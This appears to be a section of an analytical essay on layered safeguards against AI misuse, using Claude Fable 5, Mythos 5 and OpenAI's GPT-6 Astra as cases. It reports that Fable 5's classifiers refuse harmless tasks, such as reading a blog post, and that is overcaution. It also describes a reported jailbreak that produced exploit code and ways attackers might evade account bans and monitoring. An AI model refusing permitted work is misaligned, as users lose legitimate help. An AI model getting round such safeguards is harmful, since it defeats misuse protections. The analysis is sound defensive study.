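The latest models have more layers than the ones in the UK comparison. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Fable shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. Anthropic lists Fable's layers as classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

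Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that no single mechanism is perfect but says that the mechanisms "when combined make the model very difficult to misuse". It supports this mainly by describing the classifiers' wide "safety margin". The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material.

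Almost immediately after the release, outside researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, three days after the release, and Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

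Anthropic argued that the bypass had reached only the safety margin. Every other model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. On that evidence, the attacker gained little. But the episode shows how much a count of successful jailbreaks depends on who defines success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a similar dispute, in which a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after the launch and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one.

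Anthropic also reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. At the end of June, the company knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

The wide margin annoyed many legitimate users. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, IBM's head of offensive security research, complaining that Fable rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no switch to the weaker model. That is still much more interference than 1 request in 2,000, even allowing for the difference between sessions and requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the switches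 on biology questions by about 85%.

The current version keeps the same arrangement. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and invites organisations in biomedicine and cybersecurity to apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the two.

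OpenAI describes a similar stack of model refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. It added classifiers that read activations for GPT-5.6, then concentrated on refusal training for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in the model's safety overview that internal and external jailbreak testing confirmed the improvement, including over longer interactions.

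So the share of these attacks that the model failed to refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, a nearly fivefold drop. The whole stack may have improved much less, because the classifiers may already have caught most of the attacks that the new training stops, just as the judges had already caught most of the attacks that Yang's extra rules stopped. OpenAI could find out by running the classifiers on the attacks that Astra still answers.

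### Account checks, monitoring and bans

A layer outside the conversation, such as an account check, is probably more independent of the other layers than a second content check would be. A disguised prompt can get past both a guard model and the target model, but rewording it doesn't change who sent it or what else that person has asked. Account checks fail for other reasons, such as a false identity, a stolen login or a dangerous user with a clean history.

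Both companies use such layers. OpenAI handles accounts it considers higher-risk more conservatively, and has worked on safeguards that use context from several conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days. It will use the data only for safety, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 with guardrails for cybersecurity and biology* (2026). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives the purpose as catching new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests, which checks within a single conversation can't detect.

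When a developer learns of a new jailbreak, it can also search the past month's stored traffic for people who used it. This search can use information about the jailbreak that wasn't available when the real-time classifiers ran. Like other checks after the fact, it can only prevent further harm.

Anthropic's bounty programme gives some idea of how much banning accounts might achieve. Testers of the final system made about 114 attempts per hour, so the jailbreak that took 30 hours may have needed around 3,400. Cunningham and colleagues counted only testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, which would mean at least 170 refusals. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic is 0.05%, a hundredth of that threshold. A developer that suspended accounts after ten refusals would have interrupted this search more than a dozen times.

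This rough arithmetic suggests that searching for a jailbreak is much easier to notice than using one. But it is based on people who had permission to attack and no reason to hide it. A criminal could spread the attempts over many accounts, or practise on a similar system elsewhere.

The main reason to doubt that these layers are fully independent is that account risk scores and bans probably rely heavily on what the content checks flag. If someone arrives with a finished jailbreak that triggers no flags, the account layer has nothing to act on, so both layers fail together. An offline monitor that applies the same definition of harm to the same text may well miss the jailbreak too.

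Access controls can themselves become a common cause of failure. Vetted organisations get Mythos with looser safeguards, so if the vetting approves the wrong applicant, or someone steals an approved account, several layers weaken at once. Anthropic suspended Fable for everyone in June because it couldn't reliably verify users' nationality in real time. It also blocks much legitimate penetration testing on Fable until it can better restrict access to trusted users.

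Neither company appears to have published how often account checks or later monitoring catch attackers whom the content checks missed. The argument that these layers are independent of the content checks is therefore based on how they work. It is stronger than the argument for the independence of two guard models, but nobody outside the companies can verify it.

### Repair after a reported jailbreak

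After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The work took a little over two weeks, and the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block variations of it. Reason's complaint about fixing failures one at a time, like swatting mosquitoes, applies here.

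Jailbreaks go unfixed mainly because the developer never hears about them, so Anthropic is now working to get them reported. It has opened a programme for outside researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the main submission channels. It promises to start work on preliminary countermeasures to the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

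Its draft severity scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Reviewers can raise the score if the jailbreak combines with other known weaknesses to create a materially greater risk. This allows for weaknesses that are more serious together than their separate scores suggest, but it leaves that judgement to the reviewers.

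### What a higher cost of attack is worth

Developers can fairly say that attacks now take much more work. Breaking a system once took ten minutes with a known trick and now takes an expert most of a working day, and ten months' worth of paid attempts produced only one high-risk jailbreak of Anthropic's final system. Critics can reply that the UK testers broke every system they tried, and that experts broke a version of Anthropic's classifiers that had survived the bounty programme.

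These findings are compatible, and their implications depend on the attacker. Seven hours of expert work is enough to deter the merely curious and most people without the skill, but a state or well-funded group can easily supply it. The reported times are also for finding a universal jailbreak, which the finder can then reuse for many questions or share. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find and works for a month, the time spent per harmful answer can be close to zero. Bans and quick repairs matter because they shorten the period in which a jailbreak works, an effect that hours of testing alone don't capture.

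The UK institute argues that safeguards can be useful even if they are breakable. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so dangerous abilities will eventually be available from systems with weak safeguards or none. Strong defences on the leading models delay access to these abilities and give governments and defenders time to prepare. A stack that holds off most attackers for a year or two could therefore be well worth building, even if its layers are far from independent. It offers much less protection against an expert who needs only one dangerous answer from today's best model.
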